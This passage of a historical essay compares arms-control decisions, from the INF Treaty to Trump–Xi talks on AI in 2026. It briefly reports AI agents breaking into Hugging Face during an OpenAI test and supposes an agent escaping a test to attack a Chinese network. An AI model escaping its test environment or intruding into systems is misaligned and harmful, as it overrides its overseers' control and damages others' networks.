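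The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped with both verification and missile defence. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. American officials answered that nobody could verify a complete ban, the same objection that had held up the test ban under Eisenhower and Kennedy. Khrushchev had resisted even a few foreign visits a year, but Velikhov arranged for a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Its scientists set up the first station in July 1986.

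The experiment showed Soviet officials that they could let American scientists work near a secret site without much harm. *Arms Control*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times in August 1986, cited Moscow's openness to such experiments as one sign that it was ready to compromise. The experiment did not lead to a test ban, because Reagan wanted to keep testing. Its effect on the INF Treaty is hard to prove, since seismometers can help detect nuclear tests but cannot be used to count missiles.

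Velikhov's advice on SDI may have mattered more. He and other Soviet scientists had argued since 1983 that simple countermeasures could defeat a space shield for far less than the shield would cost to build. If they were right, Gorbachev could sign other arms agreements without first stopping SDI, but he did not act on that conclusion until 1987.

### Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They argued fiercely about SDI, and Gorbachev asked whether the Americans took him for an idiot. They got on better in private than either had expected. They agreed to meet again and jointly declared that nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Nitze thought the meeting was a media success but had settled nothing.

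In September 1986, frustrated by the lack of progress, Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting in Iceland. The Americans expected the meeting to prepare for a later summit. When he met Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 October, Gorbachev offered to halve both countries' long-range nuclear weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for at least ten more years and confine work on space weapons to laboratories. Nitze called it the best Soviet offer in 25 years.

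Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, worked through the night. Akhromeyev left at two in the morning to consult Gorbachev and came back an hour later with a large concession. The Soviets had wanted equal cuts, which would have left them ahead, but now agreed that both countries would reduce to equal totals. By the next day Reagan and Gorbachev had also agreed to remove the intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 each elsewhere.

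On the second afternoon they discussed giving up far more, though the records leave it unclear whether they meant all long-range weapons, all ballistic missiles or all nuclear weapons. They could not agree on whether to restrict SDI testing to laboratories. Gorbachev thought the restriction would keep the Americans from using their head start in space weapons to extract more concessions, and said that people at home would call him a fool if he gave it up. Reagan believed it would kill SDI and enrage his conservative supporters. Gorbachev had insisted that his offers were a single package, so the agreement on European missiles was lost too.

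The disagreement may have been smaller than it looked. On 30 October the Politburo decided that it could accept testing anywhere except in space, but it would not say so until the Americans had defined "laboratory". A Soviet official hinted to Shultz that the Soviet position was flexible, and Shultz wanted negotiators to discuss exactly which tests the ABM Treaty allowed. But Weinberger persuaded Reagan to forbid new limits on SDI, so Shevardnadze never revealed the Soviet concession.

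Reagan's allies and generals were alarmed by how much he had been ready to give up. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher flew to see him and got a joint statement supporting nuclear deterrence. The Joint Chiefs warned that the United States would need far larger conventional forces if it abolished ballistic missiles.

### Gorbachev unties the package

Reagan was in trouble by the end of 1986. The Democrats had won control of the Senate, and the public had learned that his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the money to rebels in Nicaragua. On 25 February 1987 Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a memorandum urging him to take advantage of this. He argued that the package "only ties our hands", because the Americans could present it as Moscow's final position and use it to excuse the deadlock. The next day the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately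 from SDI.

Yakovlev's memorandum is good evidence of an adviser's influence, because Gorbachev adopted its argument within a day. Earlier that month, the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, had also called for the same step at a peace conference in Moscow. The step was partly a return to an older policy. The *Los Angeles Times* article had reported in August 1986 that Moscow was willing to separate the European missiles from SDI, but Gorbachev had tied the two together again for Reykjavik in the hope of getting more.

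Gorbachev told the Politburo that the decision would answer "the state of public opinion around the world". The decision also made it hard for Washington to refuse, because Reagan had been offering since 1981 to abolish these missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. Shultz thought that backing out now would be "political dynamite". Some officials had put forward the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it, and they had no good argument against it once Moscow accepted.

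Shultz went to Moscow in April with tight instructions. When Gorbachev offered to scrap Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, a type the Americans did not have, Shultz had to reply that the United States wanted the right to build some. Gorbachev, baffled, pointed out that he was trying to get rid of such missiles. He also proposed more inspections than the Americans were prepared to accept on their own territory.

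Both leaders then had to deal with opponents on their own side. On 28 May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers. In July he offered to abolish both groups of missiles in Asia as well as Europe. Thatcher disliked the plan and later wrote that she had gone along with the original zero option only "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". In August the West German Chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to give up his country's older Pershing missiles. Weinberger, who had told Reagan not to negotiate for two years, resigned in November.

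### The missiles and the inspectors

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty covered only about 5 per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons and excluded missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. It required both countries to destroy the missiles and launchers but let them keep the nuclear material inside the warheads.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors did |
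|---|---|
| Baseline, in 1988 | Checked each side's declared numbers and locations |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a base had stopped working with the missiles |
| Short-notice | Visited current and former sites, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end |
| Continuous | Watched the gates of one factory in each country for up to 13 years |

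The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Satellite images could not show what was inside a container leaving the plant, so Americans stayed at the gate to check. The rest of the verification was easier because the ban was total and, as *The Strategic Concept* points out, even one missile was a violation.

American governments had demanded inspections since the 1950s, partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, they found they did not want Soviet inspectors everywhere either. Frank Carlucci, who replaced Weinberger, complained during the later talks on long-range weapons that members of Congress were worried about inspectors visiting factories in their districts. The US Navy would not let Soviet inspectors aboard its ships.

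The treaty's fiercest opponents in the Senate were Republicans. Jesse Helms accused the administration of misrepresentation, and Robert Dole, the Republican leader, said he did not trust Gorbachev. The Conservative Caucus, a pressure group, called the treaty appeasement in paid advertisements. On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The senators added a condition that no president could reinterpret the text without their consent, because Weinberger's Defense Department had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty. Reagan also wanted a treaty on long-range weapons but did not get one. His successor, George H. W. Bush, signed it with Gorbachev in 1991.

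### Protest, strength and advantage

Wittner credits the INF Treaty to the peace movement. In the early 1980s huge crowds protested against the new missiles in western Europe, and in the United States a campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals won the support of the Democratic Party. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration took the American campaign seriously enough to send officials to speak against it in fourteen major cities. Reagan attributed the zero option to the politics of nuclear weapons in western Europe. Congress would pay for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted, and only if he pursued serious arms talks. Reagan's strategists thought that public fear of nuclear war made him very vulnerable in the 1984 election.

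This argument is persuasive about why Reagan's government made proposals and kept talking, but it explains less about why he signed the treaty. The movement failed to keep the missiles out of Europe, and Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before the movement began. He also went much further at Reykjavik than most of his critics had asked, which democratic pressure cannot explain.

Bush and other Republicans said that American military strength had led the Soviets to negotiate. Gorbachev and his advisers denied it, though he described the Pershing II missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple". Without those missiles he would have had less reason to give up the SS-20s. The case that SDI helped is weaker, because the dispute over it delayed the treaty and Gorbachev signed without getting any limit on it.

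*Negotiating Primacy*, an article about the talks on long-range weapons, finds less change in American policy than either account does. It argues that Reagan's government used the language of stability to cut the Soviet missiles it feared most while protecting its own advantages in accurate missiles and advanced technology. The INF Treaty fits this argument quite well, since the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, who kept their sea-launched cruise missiles. At Reykjavik, American officials also narrowed a proposal to abolish all long-range weapons so that it covered only ballistic missiles, probably to keep their lead in bombers and cruise missiles.

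But Reagan was willing to give up every American ballistic missile, which few people seeking military primacy would have considered. His officials had written terms for the zero option that favoured the United States, and he accepted them because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The proposal passed because both he and the hawks who wanted an advantage supported it.

### The end of the treaty

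The right to inspect ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, so neither country could send inspectors to check later accusations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

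American officials also worried about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice under a withdrawal clause much like the one in the test ban, and Russia suspended its participation. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

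## Trump, Xi and agreements on AI, 2025–2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. By early December they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology, and Trump had promised "joint guardrails". Neither had signed an agreement limiting what AI his country may build. If either leader has changed course, it is Trump, who began his second term in 2025 by treating AI as a race that America had to win, while Xi had been calling for international rules for years.

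### Biden's pledge and Trump's race

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American President, agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the pledge in its published account of their meeting. It was a political commitment, and the two governments set up no way to check compliance. It also required little change from either, since neither had proposed to let a machine decide when to fire its missiles.

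Wider talks on AI went less well. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips needed to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, says American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese focused on these export controls. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that China's "number-one priority is catching up".

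Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and in July the administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A leader who believes this can still talk to a rival about accidents, but has a strong reason to refuse any limit on development.

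### Guardrails in Beijing

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When they asked which ones he meant, he answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Before the trip a White House official had said only that the administration wanted to "open up a conversation".

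Tech Times calls Mythos the immediate catalyst for this conversation. The American company Anthropic had described the model in April but declined to release it. Mythos had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that was 27 years old, and could combine several flaws into an attack without expert help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected Chinese models to have similar abilities within six to twelve months. Each government therefore had reason to worry that the other country's models might soon be used to attack its networks.

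Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for talking, telling CNBC during the summit that the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead". Trump also sounded more confident than worried, and he showed no alarm about Mythos in public. On 21 May he said that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" and that their two countries were "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). He also indicated that day that he had put off signing an executive order on AI.

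### The September channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Shortly beforehand, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI, and proposed that the two governments notify each other of dangers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as their first AI dialogue, but it was only the first since Trump returned to office.

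Trump meanwhile appeared to rule out an agreement. He rejected any international scheme to govern AI during the UN General Assembly that week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. On 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He added that China took the same position. Xi then asked in his White House speech for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

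Two days later the governments published their accounts of the visit. Both included the new channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet again by November. Bessent had called the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" on the Monday, but by the end of the week the White House had renamed them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The American government now uses the phrase for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about what researchers call superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

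The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate, and an early warning could stop the government from retaliating. The channel would not stop either country from building such an agent. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what they would tell each other. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had predicted a hotline before the summit. He told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

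Trump didn't want to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, and promised that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda in November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned in the same speech against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. Exchanging test methods would not limit what either government could release.

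### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese organisations had been renting computing power in overseas data centres, which let them use chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

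Trump took several positions on regulation that week. In his speech to the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful handling. He then told Fox News, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars in value. Back at the White House on 20 November, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

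These statements are partly compatible. By "globalist" regulation Trump may mean rules set by an international body, which he had also rejected in September, and he may find a private bargain between two leaders more acceptable. But he also opposed "anything to control" AI, which is hard to reconcile with guardrails, since they are a form of control. KJZZ describes the announcement as a new move for Trump and adds that he gave no details or timetable. He had already spoken of guardrails six months earlier, on the way home from Beijing.

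Bessent announced a more specific commitment on CNBC the same day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first statement covers every military decision, but the other two cover only major ones, and he defined neither. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

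| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | White House account of the Biden–Xi meeting |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits | Written accounts from both governments |
| November 2026 | Better communication on AI risks, with AI always under human control | Chinese account of what Xi told Trump |
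| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference |

Bessent's account of the conversation may well be accurate, since it is consistent with Xi's published remarks. But the leaders could have put it in writing if they had wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian President, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration on nuclear risks. It repeated the formula that Reagan and Gorbachev had used in Geneva, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The lack of a similar text on military AI suggests that the two sides had not agreed on the wording, or that at least one of them did not want to commit itself.

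The wording would matter a great deal, because a human is involved whether a commander confirms every strike or approves a whole operation and leaves AI to choose the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Neither government has explained how it would apply the agreement or monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

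The pledge may also have required little change in US policy. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But on 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to protect human responsibility in such systems, but Congress has not passed them.

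Trump has so far changed less than the earlier presidents who proposed or accepted limits. His government has agreed to exchange warnings and information, but it is still trying to win the AI race. The White House website, which carries *ICYMI* (2026), a release about an interview Trump gave in Shenzhen, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among his top priorities. In Hermann's scheme, Trump's shift is closer to an adjustment than to a change of program. A written limit on military AI, or on the models that companies may release, would be a larger step.

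The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. They have yet to finish an agreement on tariff cuts, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

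### What Xi wants

In his speech at the White House in September, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He accepted that they would compete, but wanted "a race of catching up with one another" instead of a fight that one side must lose. In Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), which relies on the state news agency, Xinhua. China has also called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). Xi has not said publicly which Chinese systems he would restrict.

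McGuire doubts that he would restrict any. Two days before Trump reported on the Beijing talks, McGuire wrote that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and mainly wanted better access to American chips. Trump voiced a related suspicion when he complained that the Chinese want to stop American progress. A country that is behind can gain from a general slowdown, because the country ahead has more to lose by stopping. The country behind can gain even more if the talks lead the other side to ease export controls.

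These motives are plausible, but there is some evidence that Xi's concern is real. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing worry in China about whether either government could contain the technology, even though the American side would have the most reason to dismiss his words as tactics. Xi also kept talking about AI in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rules. If he wanted only chips, he might have withheld cooperation on safety until Washington relaxed its controls.

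On the other hand, Xi gave up very little by talking. Jessica Chen Weiss of Johns Hopkins University thinks the ceremonies in Washington let him show that relations were under control and that the United States treated China as a major power. He could get that benefit even from a dialogue that never limited anything. Better evidence would be a Chinese offer to open its models to outside testing, or to delay a release, while American chip controls remained in place.

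### Who advises Trump

Bessent has done more than any other official to shape the talks. He proposed the notification system and announced the military pledge. At home he favours modest, voluntary guardrails, a position the Los Angeles Times credits with shaping the administration's policy in the months before the summit. He also takes a hard line on competition. "We must stay ahead", he told CNBC in November, arguing that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He treats the race and the rule on military decisions as separate matters, so he sees no contradiction between them. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, described the American approach to Global Times in much the same way, as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping a technological advantage.

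Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has wanted to sell American chips to China. Jensen Huang, who headed the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned, took the same view. Lutnick and Trump then faced criticism for their ties to Huang, and Lutnick's department issued the stricter rules of 16 November. Trump now says he wants to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he also warns that China will make its own. For now, Chinese companies can buy chips up to Nvidia's H200 under licence. Bessent told CNBC that everyone in the administration was following the President's instructions.

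Lutnick and Bessent's dispute is about trade, and neither man's position on chips shows whether he would support a treaty. But the dispute could still affect one. If McGuire is right about what China wants, chips are the most valuable thing the United States can offer, and Bessent's position would rule out offering them.

Vance has publicly expressed both a dislike of safety rules and a more conditional view. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he worried that if the United States paused AI development, China would not. This is an objection to pausing alone, which an agreement that also bound China might answer. But Vance did not propose one, and counting him as a supporter would be guesswork.

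In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate the federal government so that America keeps leading the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The assignment shows what Trump expects of Clayton, but it is poor evidence of Clayton's own opinions about limits on AI.

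The heads of the AI companies have asked for more than any of these officials. In September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. On 23 September the two men and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had also warned that rivalry between the United States and China could prevent the two countries from averting a catastrophe. They were asking for restraint on their own industry, which gives the warning some weight, though an agreed pace could also protect companies already ahead.

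### Incidents, companies and voters

Three developments in the second half of 2026 might have changed Trump's policy. The first came in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. In September, according to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack. Trump had already spoken of guardrails in May, but the break-in may have influenced what the two governments discussed next. They had no particular measure in mind in May, and by September they were planning a channel for incidents, the kind of measure such an attack would prompt.

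But the attack did not persuade Trump to accept limits, since he publicly ruled them out two months later. Bessent did not seem to have learned much from it either. In November he told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", although agents from an American company had carried out the best-known attack of the year. Mythos gave officials another reason to want a channel, and the available statements do not show whether it mattered more than the attack.

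The company heads' appeals had a clearer effect at home. In late September Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies, which promised to monitor what their models can do, create internal control teams, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised it as self-regulation. In early December the companies met government officials to discuss next steps. They promised to create the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said the companies wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether the companies are keeping the accord.

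Trump gave the companies part of what they had asked for. The accord and the dialogue with China cover testing and incidents, but he refused to slow development. The dialogue was not entirely the companies' doing, because Bessent had proposed the notification system before they spoke at the Security Council. Voluntary guardrails were already Trump's policy. The companies' willingness to accept auditors probably helped, since it let him act without Congress and without fighting the industry.

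The midterm elections in early November fit the timing of "joint guardrails" better. The Republicans lost heavily, and voters from both parties showed they opposed building data centres without restrictions. Within three weeks Trump was speaking of "moderate regulations". He was also under pressure from a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

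Yet at the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump kept promoting data centres and told communities to make the companies pay instead of shutting them out. If he had wanted to win back voters worried about AI, he would have had good reason to give way on data centres first. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) interviewed an analyst who connected the election losses to Trump's diplomacy, but the analyst was talking about a farm deal. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar of international relations, thought the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

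Separating these causes would require private records of Trump discussing polls or outages before Shenzhen. On the public evidence, the elections and outages may have made him more willing to use the word "regulation", and the events of the summer probably helped produce the channel. None of them has yet led him to accept a limit on American AI development.

### The campaigns for a treaty

Other governments and campaigners want much more than a channel. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, as Aguirre notes. The next day António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. Neither the United States nor China has to heed these appeals. The appeals may matter more to China, which accepted the comprehensive test ban in 1996 partly because many countries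 without nuclear weapons wanted it.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals but said governments needed to act. He wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI systems to build more capable ones. Countries would also ban companies from their markets for failing to meet basic safety requirements. A group of governments could try this without waiting for Trump and Xi, although they would have little power over a company that could do without their customers.

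ControlAI, a London campaign group, focuses on legislators and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The idea has some support in the US Congress. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Persuading legislators takes longer than persuading a president, but a treaty would need the Senate's consent in any case.

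The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying to influence Trump through his circle. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, describes "a precision persuasion campaign" aimed at about a dozen people who might convince Trump to take the lead on a treaty with Xi. They include Vance, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, the businessman Elon Musk and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The treaty would have to prevent superintelligence and grave misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. The Coalition unites ten organisations, but was operating on about $7,500 a month when Guerreschi appealed for funds before the 2026 summits.

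The Coalition's main product is a strategic memo of more than 350 pages, with profiles of the people it hopes to reach. Guerreschi concludes from several hundred articles and videos that most of these people are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race. He infers this from what they say in public, and he does not report that any of them has taken the plan to Trump. He also notes that several well-known figures, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, have spoken favourably of the Baruch Plan as a model, but says they do not belong to the Coalition.

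He supports his case with polling, writing that 63 per cent of American voters think it likely that humans will lose control of AI, 53 per cent think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity, and 77 per cent support a strong international treaty. He gives no pollster, date or question wording, so the figures are weak evidence until someone matches them to published surveys. Even if the treaty figure is accurate, support for a treaty in general does not show support for a particular one. In 1945 most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb but also thought they could not keep it for long.

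### Is Trump in Truman's position?

Guerreschi argues that Truman, "the pragmatic US president", proposed the 1946 treaty in "a very similar political context" and on the day Trump was born. The date is right, though Baruch gave the speech. The Coalition promises Trump a chance to finish what Truman started and a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes". Trump has openly sought that prize, so this appeal may work better on him than a warning about danger.

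The political comparison between Trump and Truman is weaker. Guerreschi treats Trump's low approval, which he puts at 35 to 40 per cent, as part of the opportunity. When Truman committed himself to international control in October 1945, he had no record of opposing it, and more than 70 per cent of Americans approved of him in Gallup's polls. Trump has rejected international control of AI for two years, and repeated his objection in the same week he promised guardrails.

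The Coalition's focus on advisers is better supported, because Truman took most of his reasoning from his advisers. But Stimson, Bush and Conant already worked for the government and had access to its secrets. Trump's closest equivalent is Bessent, who supports talks and voluntary safeguards but has said publicly that the United States must stay ahead.

Bush and Conant wanted an agreement because they expected the American lead to be short. Trump thinks America is one or two years ahead in AI, but he concludes that the leader should share nothing. The Coalition would have to convince him that the lead is temporary and that he cannot extend it. Truman was not fully convinced of this either, because he believed Groves's much longer estimate of the American lead.

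Truman also never had to make the concessions that the Coalition wants from Trump, because Truman's offer let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working. Trump could follow that example by proposing an AI treaty on terms that Xi was sure to refuse. The gesture would be popular and require little of him, but it would leave both countries free to keep building AI.

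## What moved the leaders, what the advisers did, and where the cases differ

The table compares eight decisions on whether to limit a dangerous technology. It leaves out the leaders on the other side, such as Stalin and Gorbachev, whose choices mattered just as much.

| Leader | Starting position | Event | Leading adviser | Main opponent | What the leader gained | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
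| Truman, 1945–46 | No earlier position | First use of the bomb | Oppenheimer on the plan, Baruch on the terms | Stalin | Credit for a bold offer, with the bombs still in hand | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | No treaty |
| Eisenhower and Kennedy, 1954–63 | Eisenhower refused a separate ban; Kennedy favoured one | Bravo fallout, later the Cuban missile crisis | Killian and Bethe, later Harriman | Strauss and Teller, later the Joint Chiefs | Less protest, and freedom to test underground | Each country's own instruments | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
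| Johnson, 1964–68 | Preferred a shared NATO force | China's first test | Gilpatric, McNamara | Rusk, at first | A legal barrier to new nuclear powers | International inspection of civilian plants | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| China's leaders, 1986–96 | Denounced both treaties | Isolation after 1989 | Sha Zukang | The weapons laboratories | Diplomatic standing | International monitoring and inspection | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty; signed the full test ban but did not ratify it |
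| Nixon on biological weapons, 1969–72 | No settled policy | Criticism of chemical warfare in Vietnam | Laird, Kissinger | The Joint Chiefs | Praise for giving up a weapon of little use | None | Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviets broke |
| Nixon on missiles, 1969–72 | Promised superiority | A tied Senate vote on missile defence | Kissinger | Senator Jackson | Limits on Soviet missiles, and an American lead in warheads | Satellites | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement |
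| Reagan, 1981–88 | Attacked earlier treaties but dreaded nuclear war | The alarms of 1983, then Gorbachev's rise | Shultz | Weinberger | The zero option he had proposed in 1981 | On-site inspection | INF Treaty, which lasted until 2019 |
| Trump, 2025–26 | Treated AI as a race | Mythos, then the attack on Hugging Face | Bessent | Trump's own doubts | A warning channel and good publicity | None | Talks and spoken pledges, with no limit on AI development |

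The last row is provisional and may be missing an opponent. The Wire China's *As Trump Heads to Beijing, Splits on China Widen at Home* (2026) contrasts the President's "relatively dovish" approach to China with the hawkishness of Congress, so senators might resist an agreement he had decided to sign.

### How the five explanations hold up

Fear of a technology does not seem to be enough to change a leader's course, since treaties mostly did not follow soon after the worst frights. Eisenhower announced his halt to testing more than four years after the Bravo test, Johnson began serious bargaining about twenty months after China's first test, and Reagan signed the INF Treaty four years after the alarms of 1983. Truman reacted fastest, backing international control within two months of Hiroshima, but his plan failed. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a test ban only nine months after the Cuban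 missile crisis, but both governments had proposed bans before it.

Shocks did more to change whom leaders listened to. Sputnik brought Killian and Bethe into the White House, where they ended up advising on nuclear tests, and China's bomb led Johnson to appoint the Gilpatric Committee. Shocks could also push leaders towards an arms race, as Hiroshima pushed Stalin and the Berlin crisis of 1961 pushed both superpowers.

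Almost every leader in the table could claim that a treaty would help his country, so the search for advantage fits most of the cases but does little to distinguish them. The leaders differed in what they expected to happen to their lead. Truman wanted to keep the American lead, which his treaty would have ended. He believed Groves, who thought the monopoly would last about twenty years, and saw little harm in waiting. Eisenhower also wanted to stay ahead, but Bethe's group told him that the United States was ahead and that a halt would help keep it there.

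Advantage is a poor explanation for cases where leaders gave up something their armed forces valued. In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to suspend small underground tests against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. At Reykjavik, Reagan was ready to give up every ballistic missile, and China's leaders ended tests that their laboratories wanted to continue.

Advice made the clearest difference to Eisenhower, who rejected the views of his weapons officials after independent scientists gave him grounds to. Within a day, Gorbachev adopted Yakovlev's argument for a separate deal on European missiles. Advice mattered less to Kennedy, who had favoured a test ban for years, and to Johnson, who shelved his committee's report. Domestic politics mattered most in the case of Nixon and missile defence, where the Pentagon accepted strict limits only after the Senate had nearly refused to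 pay for the weapon. For the other presidents, politics mainly affected when they acted and what they had to promise afterwards.

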